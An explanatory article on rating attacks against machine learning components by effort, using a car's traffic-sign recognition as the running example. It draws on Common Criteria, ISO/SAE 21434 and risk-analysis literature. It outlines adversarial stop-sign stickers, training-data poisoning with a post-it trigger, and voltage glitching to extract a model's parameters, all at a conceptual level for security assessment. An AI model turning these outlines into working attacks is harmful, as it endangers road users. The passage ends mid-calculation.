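# Attack-feasibility and attack-potential ratings in place of attack probability, applied to machine learning components

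## What effort ratings measure and where they come from

Security engineers assign attack-potential and attack-feasibility ratings to attacks on a product or component according to the effort each attack requires in time, skill, knowledge of the target, access and equipment. They use these ratings in place of the probability of an attack, which they seldom know. Evaluators use the ratings to certify smartcards and other IT products, and car makers use them to assess the risk of attacks on vehicles. Engineers can also rate attacks on a machine learning component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Applying the method there needs some care, because machine learning researchers measure attacks in their own ways.

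Many cars use a front camera and a trained model to recognise traffic signs. An attacker can compute a pattern that the model misreads, print it and stick it on a stop sign so that the car doesn't register the sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes such stickers and posters as cheap and easy to deploy. We can ask how likely this attack is, and how much it would take to carry out.

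To estimate the likelihood of an attack, an engineer would have to find out how many people want a car to miss a stop sign, how often they would act on that wish and which signs they would choose. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) states that a probability of attack is difficult to derive from motivation except at the extremes, where an attack is imminent or nobody cares to try. Effort is easier to establish because a tester can record how long the pattern took to compute, what she had to know about the model, how many minutes she spent at the sign and which printer she used, and a colleague can repeat the work.

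A success rate measures how often an attack works when someone tries it. Wang and colleagues tried published sign-hiding attacks on four vehicle models from leading brands in the United States. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, substitute model and vehicle, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. These rates don't measure the chance that a motorist will meet a sticker made for such an attack, or what the sticker cost to make.

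### Attack potential and attack feasibility

The *Common Methodology* accompanies Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for evaluating IT products, which defines attack potential as the "measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability in a target of evaluation". The target of evaluation is the product or component whose resistance the evaluator rates, here the car's sign-recognition unit. The definition does not consider harm, so a prank and a fatal manipulation can require the same attack potential.

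Engineers use the term "attack potential" for both attackers and attacks. A developer states how much potential the product's likely attackers have. An evaluator then looks for working attacks and determines the least potential each one requires. If a working attack requires no more than the assumed attackers have, the product fails the evaluation at that level.

The effort also divides into identification, which is working out an attack for the first time, and exploitation, which is repeating it on another instance of the target using a known method. Evaluators assume that identification produces a script that others can follow step by step. For the sticker, identification means computing and testing the pattern, while exploitation may need little more than printing another copy.

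ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), uses the related term attack feasibility. Attack feasibility is a property of an attack path, the ordered steps by which an attacker reaches a harmful result, and describes "the ease of successfully carrying out the corresponding set of actions". Engineers rate it very low, low, medium or high.

Attack-potential scores and feasibility ratings run in opposite directions. An attack-potential score adds points for every scarce resource the attacker must have. An attack that a layman can finish in a day, with public information, unlimited access and ordinary tools, scores zero, and almost anybody could carry it out. A low score therefore means high feasibility. It is good for the defender if an attack requires high attack potential, but bad if its feasibility is high or the expected attackers have high potential themselves.

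### The five factors

Evaluators who follow the *Common Methodology* consider five factors, and the automotive standard's attack-potential approach has the same five:

- **Elapsed time:** how long an attacker needs to find the vulnerability, develop a method and mount the attack.
- **Expertise:** how much general skill in the technology and in ways of attacking it the work demands, from none to several experts in different fields.
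- **Knowledge of the target:** how closely the developer guards the information about this particular product that the attacker must have.
- **Window of opportunity:** how much access to the target the attack needs, in time or in number of samples, and how hard that access is to get.
- **Equipment:** whether the attacker can manage with ordinary tools or needs specialised or purpose-built ones.

The factors are not independent. Expertise or better equipment can reduce the time an attack takes, and a tool that an expert publishes free online can reduce the expertise the next attacker needs. Motivation is not on the list, although the Common Criteria manual describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation. Developers consider it earlier, when they judge how much skill and money attackers would be willing to commit.

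### From IT products to road vehicles

A group of nations that recognise one another's security certificates developed the Common Criteria and its evaluation manual so that consumers could compare the results of independent evaluations. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC then published the criteria as ISO/IEC 15408 and the manual as ISO/IEC 18045. For the 2022 edition, the ISO/IEC text came first. The attack-potential method is in the manual, so automotive engineers usually cite ISO/IEC 18045 for it.

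Attack-potential rating entered car security through EVITA, a European research project on protecting the networks inside vehicles. The project started in July 2008 with funding for 36 months, according to *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* by Ruddle, Ward and colleagues. Cars of the time already contained up to 70 electronic control units, and wireless links between vehicles were about to expose them to outsiders. The project needed to rank threats but had little basis for doing so. EVITA's 2009 slide presentation, *Vehicular On-board Security*, states that nobody can quantify severity and probability in many applications.

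In *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks*, Henniger, Apvrille and colleagues assume, to be on the safe side, that somebody will carry out every possible attack that promises any benefit. They then estimate only the chance that an attack succeeds once launched, which depends on the attacker's potential and the potential the system can withstand. They give an attack a high "attack probability" if it requires little potential, because many people are capable of it, and a low one if it requires a great deal. They adopted the five factors and converted the total into a class from 5 (most probable) to 1.

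This is a ranking by effort under another name. The classes are not frequencies, so class 4 is not twice as probable as class 2. The reasoning also relies on the assumption about attempts, which is prudent for a designer but probably false in practice, since many crimes that would be easy are never attempted.

ISO/SAE 21434 followed in August 2021 and replaced SAE J3061, from 2016. It uses the term "feasibility" instead of "probability", and engineers express risk in terms of attack feasibility and impact, which they combine in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) point out in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that the standard prescribes what to do but leaves users to decide much of how to do it, including exactly what the grades mean. Attack potential is one of three methods the standard offers for rating feasibility.

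| Method | Name of the grade | Easiest attacks | Hardest attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Attack potential required | Basic | Beyond High |
| Henniger and colleagues | Attack probability | 5 | 1 |
| ISO/SAE | Attack feasibility | High | Very low |

Use of ISO 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 155 sets legal requirements for approving vehicles' cyber security and the systems used to manage it. The regulation covers passenger cars, goods vehicles, trailers with at least one electronic control unit, and quads with automated driving from Level 3 upwards. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* dates the original text to 22 January 2021, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) incorporates a third supplement, in force since 10 January 2025. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (last updated May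 2026) that the regulation's requirements map closely onto ISO 21434. Manufacturers seeking approval therefore have good reason to produce the threat analyses that the standard describes, including feasibility ratings.

### Attacks on machine learning models

The developer of a sign-recognition model chooses a network and a large set of labelled images, and a training algorithm adjusts the network until it labels images well enough. She does not write down what a stop sign looks like. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of the German Federal Office for Information Security, stress that people usually cannot understand why the finished model gives the answers it does. The model can therefore have a fault that a reviewer could not trace to any line of code.

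In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and crafts an input, called an adversarial example, that makes it err at run time. The computed sticker is an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the training process so that the trained model misbehaves. Berghoff and colleagues illustrate poisoning with a yellow post-it. The poisoned model reads ordinary stop signs and speed limit signs correctly, but it takes a stop sign with the post-it for a speed limit of 100. Ordinary test images do not expose the fault. A passer-by could not tell the post-it from an evasion sticker, but the poisoning attacker's effort went into getting access to the training set. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations for the US standards institute NIST, covers the wider vocabulary.

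Researchers also sort attacks by what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a substitute model and uses it on the real one, hoping both make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat to commercial sign recognition because manufacturers keep their models closed.

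It is unclear how well attacks transfer. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents *DiffSign*, a method for making patches that look like logos or street art but that a model classifies as a particular sign. DiffSign optimises the patches white-box, and the paper reports strong transfer to the systems of two production car brands, which is hard to reconcile with the 28 failures out of 30.

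Part of the explanation may be that the attacks had different goals. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore fool the system at every moment when it could detect the sign, whereas an attacker who wants a false sign to appear needs to succeed only once. With ten such moments, treated as independent for simplicity, a hiding attack that works 80% of the time at each moment would succeed in about 11% of passes (0.8¹⁰), while an appearing attack that works only 20% of the time at each moment would succeed in about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

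The attack success rate is the share of attempts, under stated conditions, that produce the result the attacker wants. In the example, the rate depends heavily on those conditions and on whether an attempt means one image or one drive past the sign.

Two more measures come from laboratory work. A perturbation budget is the largest change to an input that the evaluator allows the attacker. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the double bars stand for a distance of the evaluator's choice, often the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when the attacker may alter each of them within the budget. If the success rate counts only images that the model got right beforehand, then

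robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

If a model classifies 95% of images correctly and an attack succeeds on 40% of those, its robust accuracy is 57%. This figure covers only the attacks the evaluator tried, and a better attack would lower it.

### Why a perturbation budget does not measure effort

A budget is a distance between two images. Effort is the work that a person has to do. The two can come apart completely.

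Attacks with the same perturbation budget can take different amounts of effort. Suppose the budget lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, too little for most people to notice. An attacker who has the model's parameters may need seconds on an ordinary computer to find a harmful change of that size. An attacker without them may need thousands of queries, or a good substitute model and some luck. To use the change against a moving car, either attacker would probably have to break into the vehicle's electronics and alter the image between the camera and the model.

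An attack can change an image a lot and still take little effort. The stickers in *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) look like plain black and white rectangles, and the same sticker goes in the same place on any street sign. A black rectangle over white lettering shifts pixel values across most of the scale, so a perturbation budget of 8 excludes it, but a person at the roadside could apply it in a moment. The paper tests the stickers virtually, on Street View images with a commonly used recognition model, so its evidence supports the point about effort better than any claim about real cars.

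*DiffSign* patches differ from both. They are large and visible, but they can be placed on a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle, where passers-by take them for decoration. Pixel distance does not measure this kind of disguise, but an effort rating accounts for it under window of opportunity, because an attacker whom nobody suspects has more time.

A tighter perturbation budget can increase the effort an attack takes, because the attacker has fewer changes to choose from and may need more computing time or more queries to find one that works. But there is no fixed way to convert budget into effort, since effort also depends on the attacker's access and on the tools that others have already published. An engineer who has only a robust accuracy at some ε still has to find values for all five factors.

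### Assurance cases

An assurance case is one way for engineers to justify a system to a customer, a regulator or their own management, as they often have to do. It is a structured argument made up of a main claim about the system, narrower claims that support it, the evidence for each claim and the assumptions behind the reasoning. ISO/SAE define the automotive version, the cybersecurity case, as a "structured argument supported by evidence to state that risks are not unreasonable". In the same standard, a "cybersecurity claim" is a statement about a risk, which is narrower than an assurance claim. An assurance claim for the sign-recognition unit might be that nobody without specialised equipment and inside knowledge can make it miss a stop sign. The evidence would be a set of attack tests and an effort rating for each attack that worked, and one assumption would be that outsiders do not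 have the model's parameters. If the parameters leak, the test records are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim.

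## When an effort rating can replace a probability

Safety engineers can test a thousand brake sensors, count the failures and estimate how often the next one will fail. Risk analysts have tried to treat attacks in the same way. One common formula, which the US Department of Homeland Security has applied to terrorism, multiplies three estimates:

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs × consequence of a successful attack.

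An effort rating does not estimate the first factor and gives only a little information about the second. This omission is serious if someone could have estimated both factors well, but minor if the estimates would have been guesses.

### Attackers who read and choose

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this formula suits earthquakes and machine faults but not human attackers. Probabilistic risk assessment began with nuclear reactor accidents, where pumps and valves do not respond to what an analyst writes about them. An attacker may read the analysis, or guess its contents, and act accordingly.

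In the first example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, based on how difficult each would be to carry out. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders have probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. He chooses the middle one, so the attacks the experts ranked most likely have a probability of zero. Another attacker has no idea what will work and attempts whatever the defenders ranked as most likely to succeed. This time the ranking comes true, but a random ranking would have too, because he follows whatever ranking the defenders make.

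The experts who ranked the five attacks judged technical difficulty and reported it as likelihood, much as Henniger and colleagues did for cars. Their judgement of difficulty may have been good. The best argument for rating effort is that an attacker who reads the threat analysis can make its probabilities wrong by changing his plans, but changing his plans does not make a hard attack easier. For example, computing a sticker for a stop sign takes about as long whether or not the attacker has seen the carmaker's threat analysis. A leaked analysis might save him some research, which a rater would score under knowledge of the target.

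Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because attackers also do research. Brown and Cox imagine two attack plans. Plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and without any defense a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. The attacker can make only one attempt. On the usual analysis he will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B.

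But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he chooses B with probability 0.6 and falls back on A with probability 0.4. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from the same figures, for this case and two others. In the last column, he can test both plans and prefers A when both would work.

| Defence | Attacker can test neither plan | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
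|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Heavy protection against B is the best choice only if the attacker can test neither plan. A defender who doesn't know which column applies does better to protect lightly against both, because the worst case is then 144,000 expected deaths instead of 342,000 or 612,000. Brown and Cox recommend choosing this way, by the worst result over all the probabilities that the defender's knowledge allows. An effort rating also depends on the attacker's opportunities for research. For example, an attacker who can buy the same car can test stickers on it in a private yard, and a rater counts that access under window of opportunity.

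Records of past attacks can mislead as well. Brown and Cox give invented figures for two types of attack:

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group of attackers succeeds more often with type B, but a defender who sees only the bottom row will conclude that type A is four times as likely to succeed. Type A looks stronger there because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and attackers move to B, each group's success rate will roughly double. An engineer who rates effort has to state what expertise each attack needs, so she would at least have looked at the two groups separately.

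Most engineers don't have even a misleading table of attack frequencies. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) point out that only systems with fairly modest security suffer enough breaches to study, and that owners may not notice all of them. They also doubt that anyone could list every possible attack in advance, because attackers sometimes succeed by inventing new ones. Past frequencies are then a poor guide to future attacks. A carmaker that has recorded no sticker attacks in ten years may face different odds once somebody publishes a pattern that works.

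### The case for keeping probabilities

Ezell and colleagues claimed in a paper that estimating the probability of an attack is fundamentally no different from estimating the probability of an engineering failure. Brown and Cox criticised the paper, Ezell defended it, and Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011).

Ezell mainly argued that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox reply that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they don't have. Ezell also complained that toy examples do not prove that the proposed alternative would work at full scale. That is a fair criticism of the alternative, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim about the formula. Ezell also cited a US system for forecasting political crises whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quote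 an evaluation of that system, which found that naive models could come close to both figures using little more than past events and facts such as population size. A model that only projects past events forward will miss every new conflict, and a defender most needs to foresee new conflicts.

Brown and Cox have the stronger argument in this exchange, but it is narrower than it might seem. They object to using a single number for what the attacker will choose. They use probabilities throughout their own examples, and they say that a defender can and should model what an attacker might learn.

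Littlewood and colleagues defend a wider use of probability, treating it as a person's degree of belief given what that person knows. They hold that this is no less scientific than a long-run frequency. A system's owner and an attacker can assign different probabilities to the same breach without either being mistaken, because the owner may know the system thoroughly but not which attacks will come, while the attacker knows what she will try but not how the system will respond.

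In practice, too, a carmaker with money to fix only one of two weaknesses has to take some view of who would exploit them, even if it doesn't write that view down. Henniger and colleagues state their assumption about attempts, which in effect sets the probability of an attempt to one.

### Effort in the place of time

Littlewood and colleagues looked for a probability that would not depend on how often people attack. They modeled their approach on reliability engineering, which treats the time until the next failure as a random quantity. Time is a poor measure of resistance to deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, however weak it is. They therefore replaced time with the attacker's effort, which covers money, hours, experience and ability.

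Let E be the effort that attackers spend before the next breach. The security function is

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system survives an attack effort of e. The hazard rate, h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E, gives the chance of a breach in the next small unit of effort if none has happened so far. In the simplest case the hazard rate is a constant λ. Then R(e) = exp(−λe), and the mean effort to a breach is 1/λ. If the mean is ten weeks of skilled work, an attacker who spends one week has a chance of 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

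Effort can also describe attacks that hardly involve time. Littlewood and colleagues mention a bribe, whose success depends on the size of the offer, and a Trojan horse, which the attacker prepares before the system is in use and can trigger later with almost no effort. Berghoff and colleagues describe a post-it attack of the Trojan horse kind.

To work out the chance of a breach within a year, an owner would also need to know how much effort attackers will spend in that year. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately set this question aside because they thought it more natural to treat security as the ability to resist a given effort than to average over all possible attackers. Attack-potential ratings also describe resistance to a given effort.

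They doubted that the hazard rate would stay constant. Attackers will probably try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success per hour should fall as the good ideas run out. But attackers also learn from their failures, which should raise that chance. The two effects may roughly cancel out, but nobody knew whether they do. They were also unsure whether R(e) falls to zero as effort grows without limit, since some systems might withstand any amount of effort.

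If several attackers work independently and the hazard rate is constant, the chance of a breach depends only on their total effort. Ten people who each spend one week on the system above have a 63% chance of at least one breach (1 − exp(−1)), the same as one person who spends ten weeks. But if all ten try the same ideas in the same order, they achieve no more than one person does in a week, and the chance is still 9.5%. For this reason, Littlewood and colleagues doubted that attackers work independently.

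An evaluator's score records roughly how much effort one team spent on a successful attack. Another team might have found an easier way, so the score gives only an upper bound on the minimum effort needed.

### What people found when they tried to measure it

In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) describe what they believed was the first experiment of this kind. They let final-year computer engineering students attack a network of 22 Unix workstations at a Swedish university while other people were using it. They wanted 10 to 15 attackers, planted no weaknesses and gave every student an ordinary account. They took effort to include education, skill, experience, time and money, but had no way of merging these into one number, so they chose students of similar expertise. Evaluators today instead use points tables, which fix in advance how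 many weeks count the same as a given amount of expertise.

In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson used data from intrusion experiments to propose that attackers go through a learning phase, a standard phase and an innovative phase. Successes should be rare while attackers are learning, and rare again once they have used up the standard methods and have to invent new ones. In the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, as a constant hazard rate would predict. This supports the comparison with reliability for ordinary attacks on ordinary systems, but it gives little help with attacks that need high attack potential, because those require new methods.

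Later work mostly calculated effort instead of observing it. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, modelled how long an attacker would need to compromise a component, based on its known vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill. They applied the model to an industrial control system before and after improvements. The improvements removed 86% of the vulnerabilities, but by the model's estimate, the time to compromise the component on the easiest attack path rose by only 13% to 30%. An attacker needs just one way in, so counting repaired vulnerabilities can greatly overstate the gain. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt (2022), in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*, updated the method for industrial control systems, but the updated method still covers only reported vulnerabilities.

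Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, surveyed attempts to quantify security between 1981 and 2008 and found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear", a finding that also covers effort measures. Effort is preferable to probability because testers can observe it, but very few have yet checked it against real attacks.

### Cost, payoff and motive

Economists have a simpler measure, the cost to break, which *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in a system. The paper proposes measuring it with rewards. If a tester sells a company an exploit for a rival's product at $5,000, a criminal could have bought it at the same price, so the rival's cost to break is at most $5,000. To find a lower limit for its own product, the company offers a standing reward,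 repairs every weakness people report and waits until the reports stop. The cost to break is then at least the reward, provided the people who could find another weakness have heard of the offer and care about the money.

A system that costs $1,000 to break might seem strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. Schechter adds a condition in a footnote: the thief must not be able to spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, build on this point. A thief who finds a weakness in a widely used product can rob one owner after another until the defenders discover the method and repair it. Suppose each theft succeeds with probability s and yields loot L. The thief faces a punishment worth F with probability c, and each theft exposes the method with probability d. One theft brings an expected profit of sL − cF, and the thief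 can use the method again with probability 1 − d. Adding up the series gives the value of the method to the thief:

V = (sL − cF) / d.

With L = $100, s = 0.5, c = 0.01 and F = $1,000, each theft is worth $40. If d is 0.05, the method is worth $800, so a thief would pay $600 to develop it. If better monitoring raises d to 0.1, the value falls to $400 and the thief would no longer pay that. The attack is no harder, so its effort rating would not change.

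Deterrence works in a similar way. Schechter and Smith cite a study in which burglars were less likely to rob homes that showed signs the owners would report the crime. A warning about prosecution could make an attack rarer without making it more difficult.

The thief's calculation doesn't fit every attacker. A person who hides a stop sign, for example, steals nothing. Insiders can attack more cheaply because they already have access and knowledge. Competitors gain from the victim's losses and may be content with a single target. Terrorists, according to Schechter and Smith, benefit from damage even if they steal nothing, and probably feel they have less to lose if caught.

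Software security offers some evidence that easy attacks are not always frequent. Many organisations rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which takes into account how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it allows. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) cites several studies in which these scores correlate poorly with attacks in the wild. CVSS is not an attack-potential rating, and it mixes effort with harm, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that attackers use every easy attack.

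In a Common Criteria evaluation, developers consider motive when they judge which attackers are likely, so motive affects the pass mark but not the score of each attack. If a carmaker first uses sign recognition to display a speed limit and later lets it control the brakes, saboteurs have more reason to attack it. The score for an attack that puts a sticker on a sign stays the same, but the old pass mark may be too low.

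### Converting a rating into a probability

Suppose N people are capable of an attack. Within some period, say a year, each of them attempts it with probability a, and an attempt succeeds with probability s. If all of this is independent, one person brings off a successful attack with probability a·s and does not with probability 1 − a·s. The probability that none of them succeeds is (1 − a·s)^N, so the probability of at least one successful attack is

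P = 1 − (1 − a·s)^N.

Let a be 0.001, so that one capable person in a thousand tries, and let s be 0.5.

| Capable attackers (N) | Probability of at least one success (P) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

An effort rating roughly indicates N. Few people can carry out an attack that needs experts in several fields and purpose-built equipment, while a great many can carry out one that needs a home printer. But no scheme translates a band into a headcount, so the rating gives N to an order of magnitude at best. It gives little information about a or s, which matter just as much. With 10,000 capable people, cutting a from 0.001 to 0.00001 reduces P from 99% to about 5%.

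Henniger and colleagues assumed that every capable person makes an attempt. In the formula, a is then 1, and ten people are enough to bring P to 99.9%.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will publish a tool that gives every attacker a 50% success rate, and that without it nobody can succeed. The average s is then 0.05. With N = 10,000 and a = 0.001, the formula gives a 39% chance of at least one successful attack. The correct figure is about 10%, because a success is almost certain if the tool appears and impossible if it doesn't. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.5 either way. The dependence makes a year with any successful attacks less likely, but such a year has about five of them on average.

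Repeated attempts raise the same difficulty. If each try succeeds with probability s and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − s)^k. In Wang and colleagues' tests of sign-hiding attacks on commercial cars, however, an attack on a given sign and vehicle either always worked or never did. Applying the formula to their 6.67% success rate would give about a 75% chance of success over twenty tries, but someone who had picked a combination that fails would gain nothing by repeating the attack.

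### Schemes that do estimate likelihood

In other widely used schemes, the assessor judges likelihood directly. Under NIST's risk assessment guide, SP 800-30, she grades how likely an adversary is to start an attack, based on his capability, intent and how closely he targets the organisation. She then grades how likely the attack is to cause harm once it has begun, and combines the two grades in a table. An attack that almost nobody will start but that would almost certainly cause harm gets a low overall likelihood.

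OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a risk rating method that scores eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9. Four describe the attackers: their skill, motive, opportunity and number. The other four describe the weakness: how easy it is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, how well known it is and how likely defenders are to detect its use. The assessor averages the eight scores, and an average of 6 or more means high likelihood.

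| Quantity | Attack-potential rating | NIST SP 800-30 | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many can do it (N) | The five effort factors | Capability | Skill, opportunity, number of attackers |
| Whether they try (a) | Not rated | Intent, targeting | Motive |
| Whether it works (s) | Only that it worked for the evaluator | Likelihood of harm once begun | Ease of exploit, detection |

These schemes require the assessor to write down a view on motive, so a colleague can dispute it. But nobody can check that view in a laboratory, and it may have little effect on the result. The formula for P gives an attack that nobody wants to make a probability of zero, but in OWASP's average, dropping motive from 9 to 1 lowers the result by only one point. If the other seven factors average 7, an attack with hardly any reward still scores 6.25 and counts as highly likely.

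### When the rating gives the right order

An effort rating can completely replace a probability only when nobody in a given class of attackers can carry out the attack. N is then zero for that class, so P is zero whatever the values of a and s. For example, a claim that no layman with ordinary tools can make the unit miss a stop sign doesn't require an estimate of how many laymen would want to do so. The claim does depend on the evaluator having found the easiest attack.

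Ranking attacks that some people can carry out takes more. As long as the probabilities are small, P is close to N·a·s. Attack 1 is then more probable than attack 2 when

N₁/N₂ > (a₂·s₂)/(a₁·s₁).

Ranking attacks by effort also ranks them correctly by probability if the gap in the number of capable people (N) is wider than any opposite gap in willingness (a) and success. This is most plausible when both attacks serve the same purpose for the same people. Compare a sticker that hides a stop sign with a break-in to the car's electronics that deletes the sign from the camera image. Both attackers want the car to drive through the junction, so a may be much the same, and anyone who can manage the break-in can surely make a sticker. If the sticker works 7% of the time and the break-in 90%, the sticker is still the more probable attack if more than about 13 times as many people can make one. That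 seems likely, though the rating alone does not establish it. For attacks in neighbouring bands, the gap in N may be much smaller, which makes the effort ranking less reliable.

The order can change when the defender acts on it. Once the carmaker has dealt with the sticker attack, people who still want to hide the sign will consider the next attack on the list. This raises *a* for that attack, but its effort score stays the same.

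Attacks with different motives are the hardest to rank. Suppose 10,000 people could play a certain prank on a car, but only one in 100,000 would try in a given year. If each attempt succeeds with probability s = 0.5, the probability of at least one successful prank that year is about 5%. Now suppose only ten engineers at a supplier could tamper with the training data, but they are in a bitter dispute with their employer and each has a 50% chance of trying. With the same s, the probability of at least one success is 94%. An effort rating would rank the prank first. It also wouldn't give a safety engineer a number to compare with the failure rate of a brake sensor.

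## Choosing a rating scheme and computing the score

An engineer ranking attacks by effort has to choose a points scheme, and the choice can change the result. Automotive engineers can use any of three methods from ISO/SAE 21434. Evaluators of IT products and smartcards have their own points tables.

One attack is enough to compare the rating schemes. Suppose the sign-recognition unit stores its model's parameters in firmware, and a diagnostic tool can read the memory only after the chip has checked that the tool is authorised. In a voltage glitch, an attacker connects a device to the chip's power supply and briefly disturbs the voltage during this check. If the timing is right, the processor skips the instruction that refuses access, and the attacker can copy the memory. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) cites a 2018 attack of this kind on an instrument cluster, which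 took about three days and 300,000 glitch attempts to extract the complete firmware. On the sign-recognition unit, the attacker would obtain the model's parameters and could then use them to compute adversarial stickers in a white-box attack.

### The automotive points table

Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 contains example values for the attack-potential approach:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
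| Elapsed time | up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
| Expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

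The engineer picks one level for each factor and adds the points. A sum of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The levels are based on those of Common Criteria, whose manual explains them in more detail. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and hardware and the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only if different steps need experts in different fields. A developer shares restricted information with partners under a non-disclosure agreement. Information at the next level stays within particular teams, and only a few individuals know the most closely guarded information. Access is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten samples of the product, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred, and difficult beyond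 that. Specialised equipment is something an attacker can buy or build without undue effort. Bespoke equipment is made to order, restricted or very expensive.

Breier and Hou rate the glitch for two attackers: one who has to find the right moment and voltage by experiment, and a later one who has the published procedure and the same equipment.

| Factor | First attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|
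| Elapsed time | up to 1 month: 4 | up to 1 week: 1 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 4 | specialised: 4 |
| **Sum** | **14 (medium)** | **8 (high)** |

Both attackers have unlimited access because they own the car or have bought a spare unit. A follower who works in a repair shop has only moderate access, which raises the sum to 12, but the feasibility is still high. A follower who has to remove the unit from a stranger's car and put it back unnoticed scores 18, which is medium feasibility. But the model's parameters are probably the same in every car of the type, so an attacker who wants them can use any unit, and the engineer should rate the attacker who has a spare unit.

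ISO/SAE 21434 does not separate identification from exploitation, so the engineer must decide which column to use. Breier and Hou recommend the follower's column unless there is evidence that attackers must repeat the search on every unit. That seems right for a risk assessment, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives attack procedures plenty of time to spread. The first attacker's score is still worth recording because it measures how much work the first successful attack takes.

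### Attack vector and CVSS

Annex G also offers two quicker methods. The simplest uses only the attack vector, which is how the attacker reaches the target. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium from an adjacent network, low if the attack needs local access to the system and very low if it needs physical access. The voltage glitch needs physical access, so its feasibility is very low for every attacker, however good the published instructions are.

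The other method uses the part of CVSS that scores how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw:

E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

V stands for the attack vector, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges the attacker needs beforehand and U for whether a user has to do something. Each has a weight below 1, and easier conditions have larger weights. For the glitch, V is 0.20 because it needs physical access, and C is 0.44 because the attack is complex. P and U are both 0.85, since the attacker needs neither an account nor anybody's help. This gives

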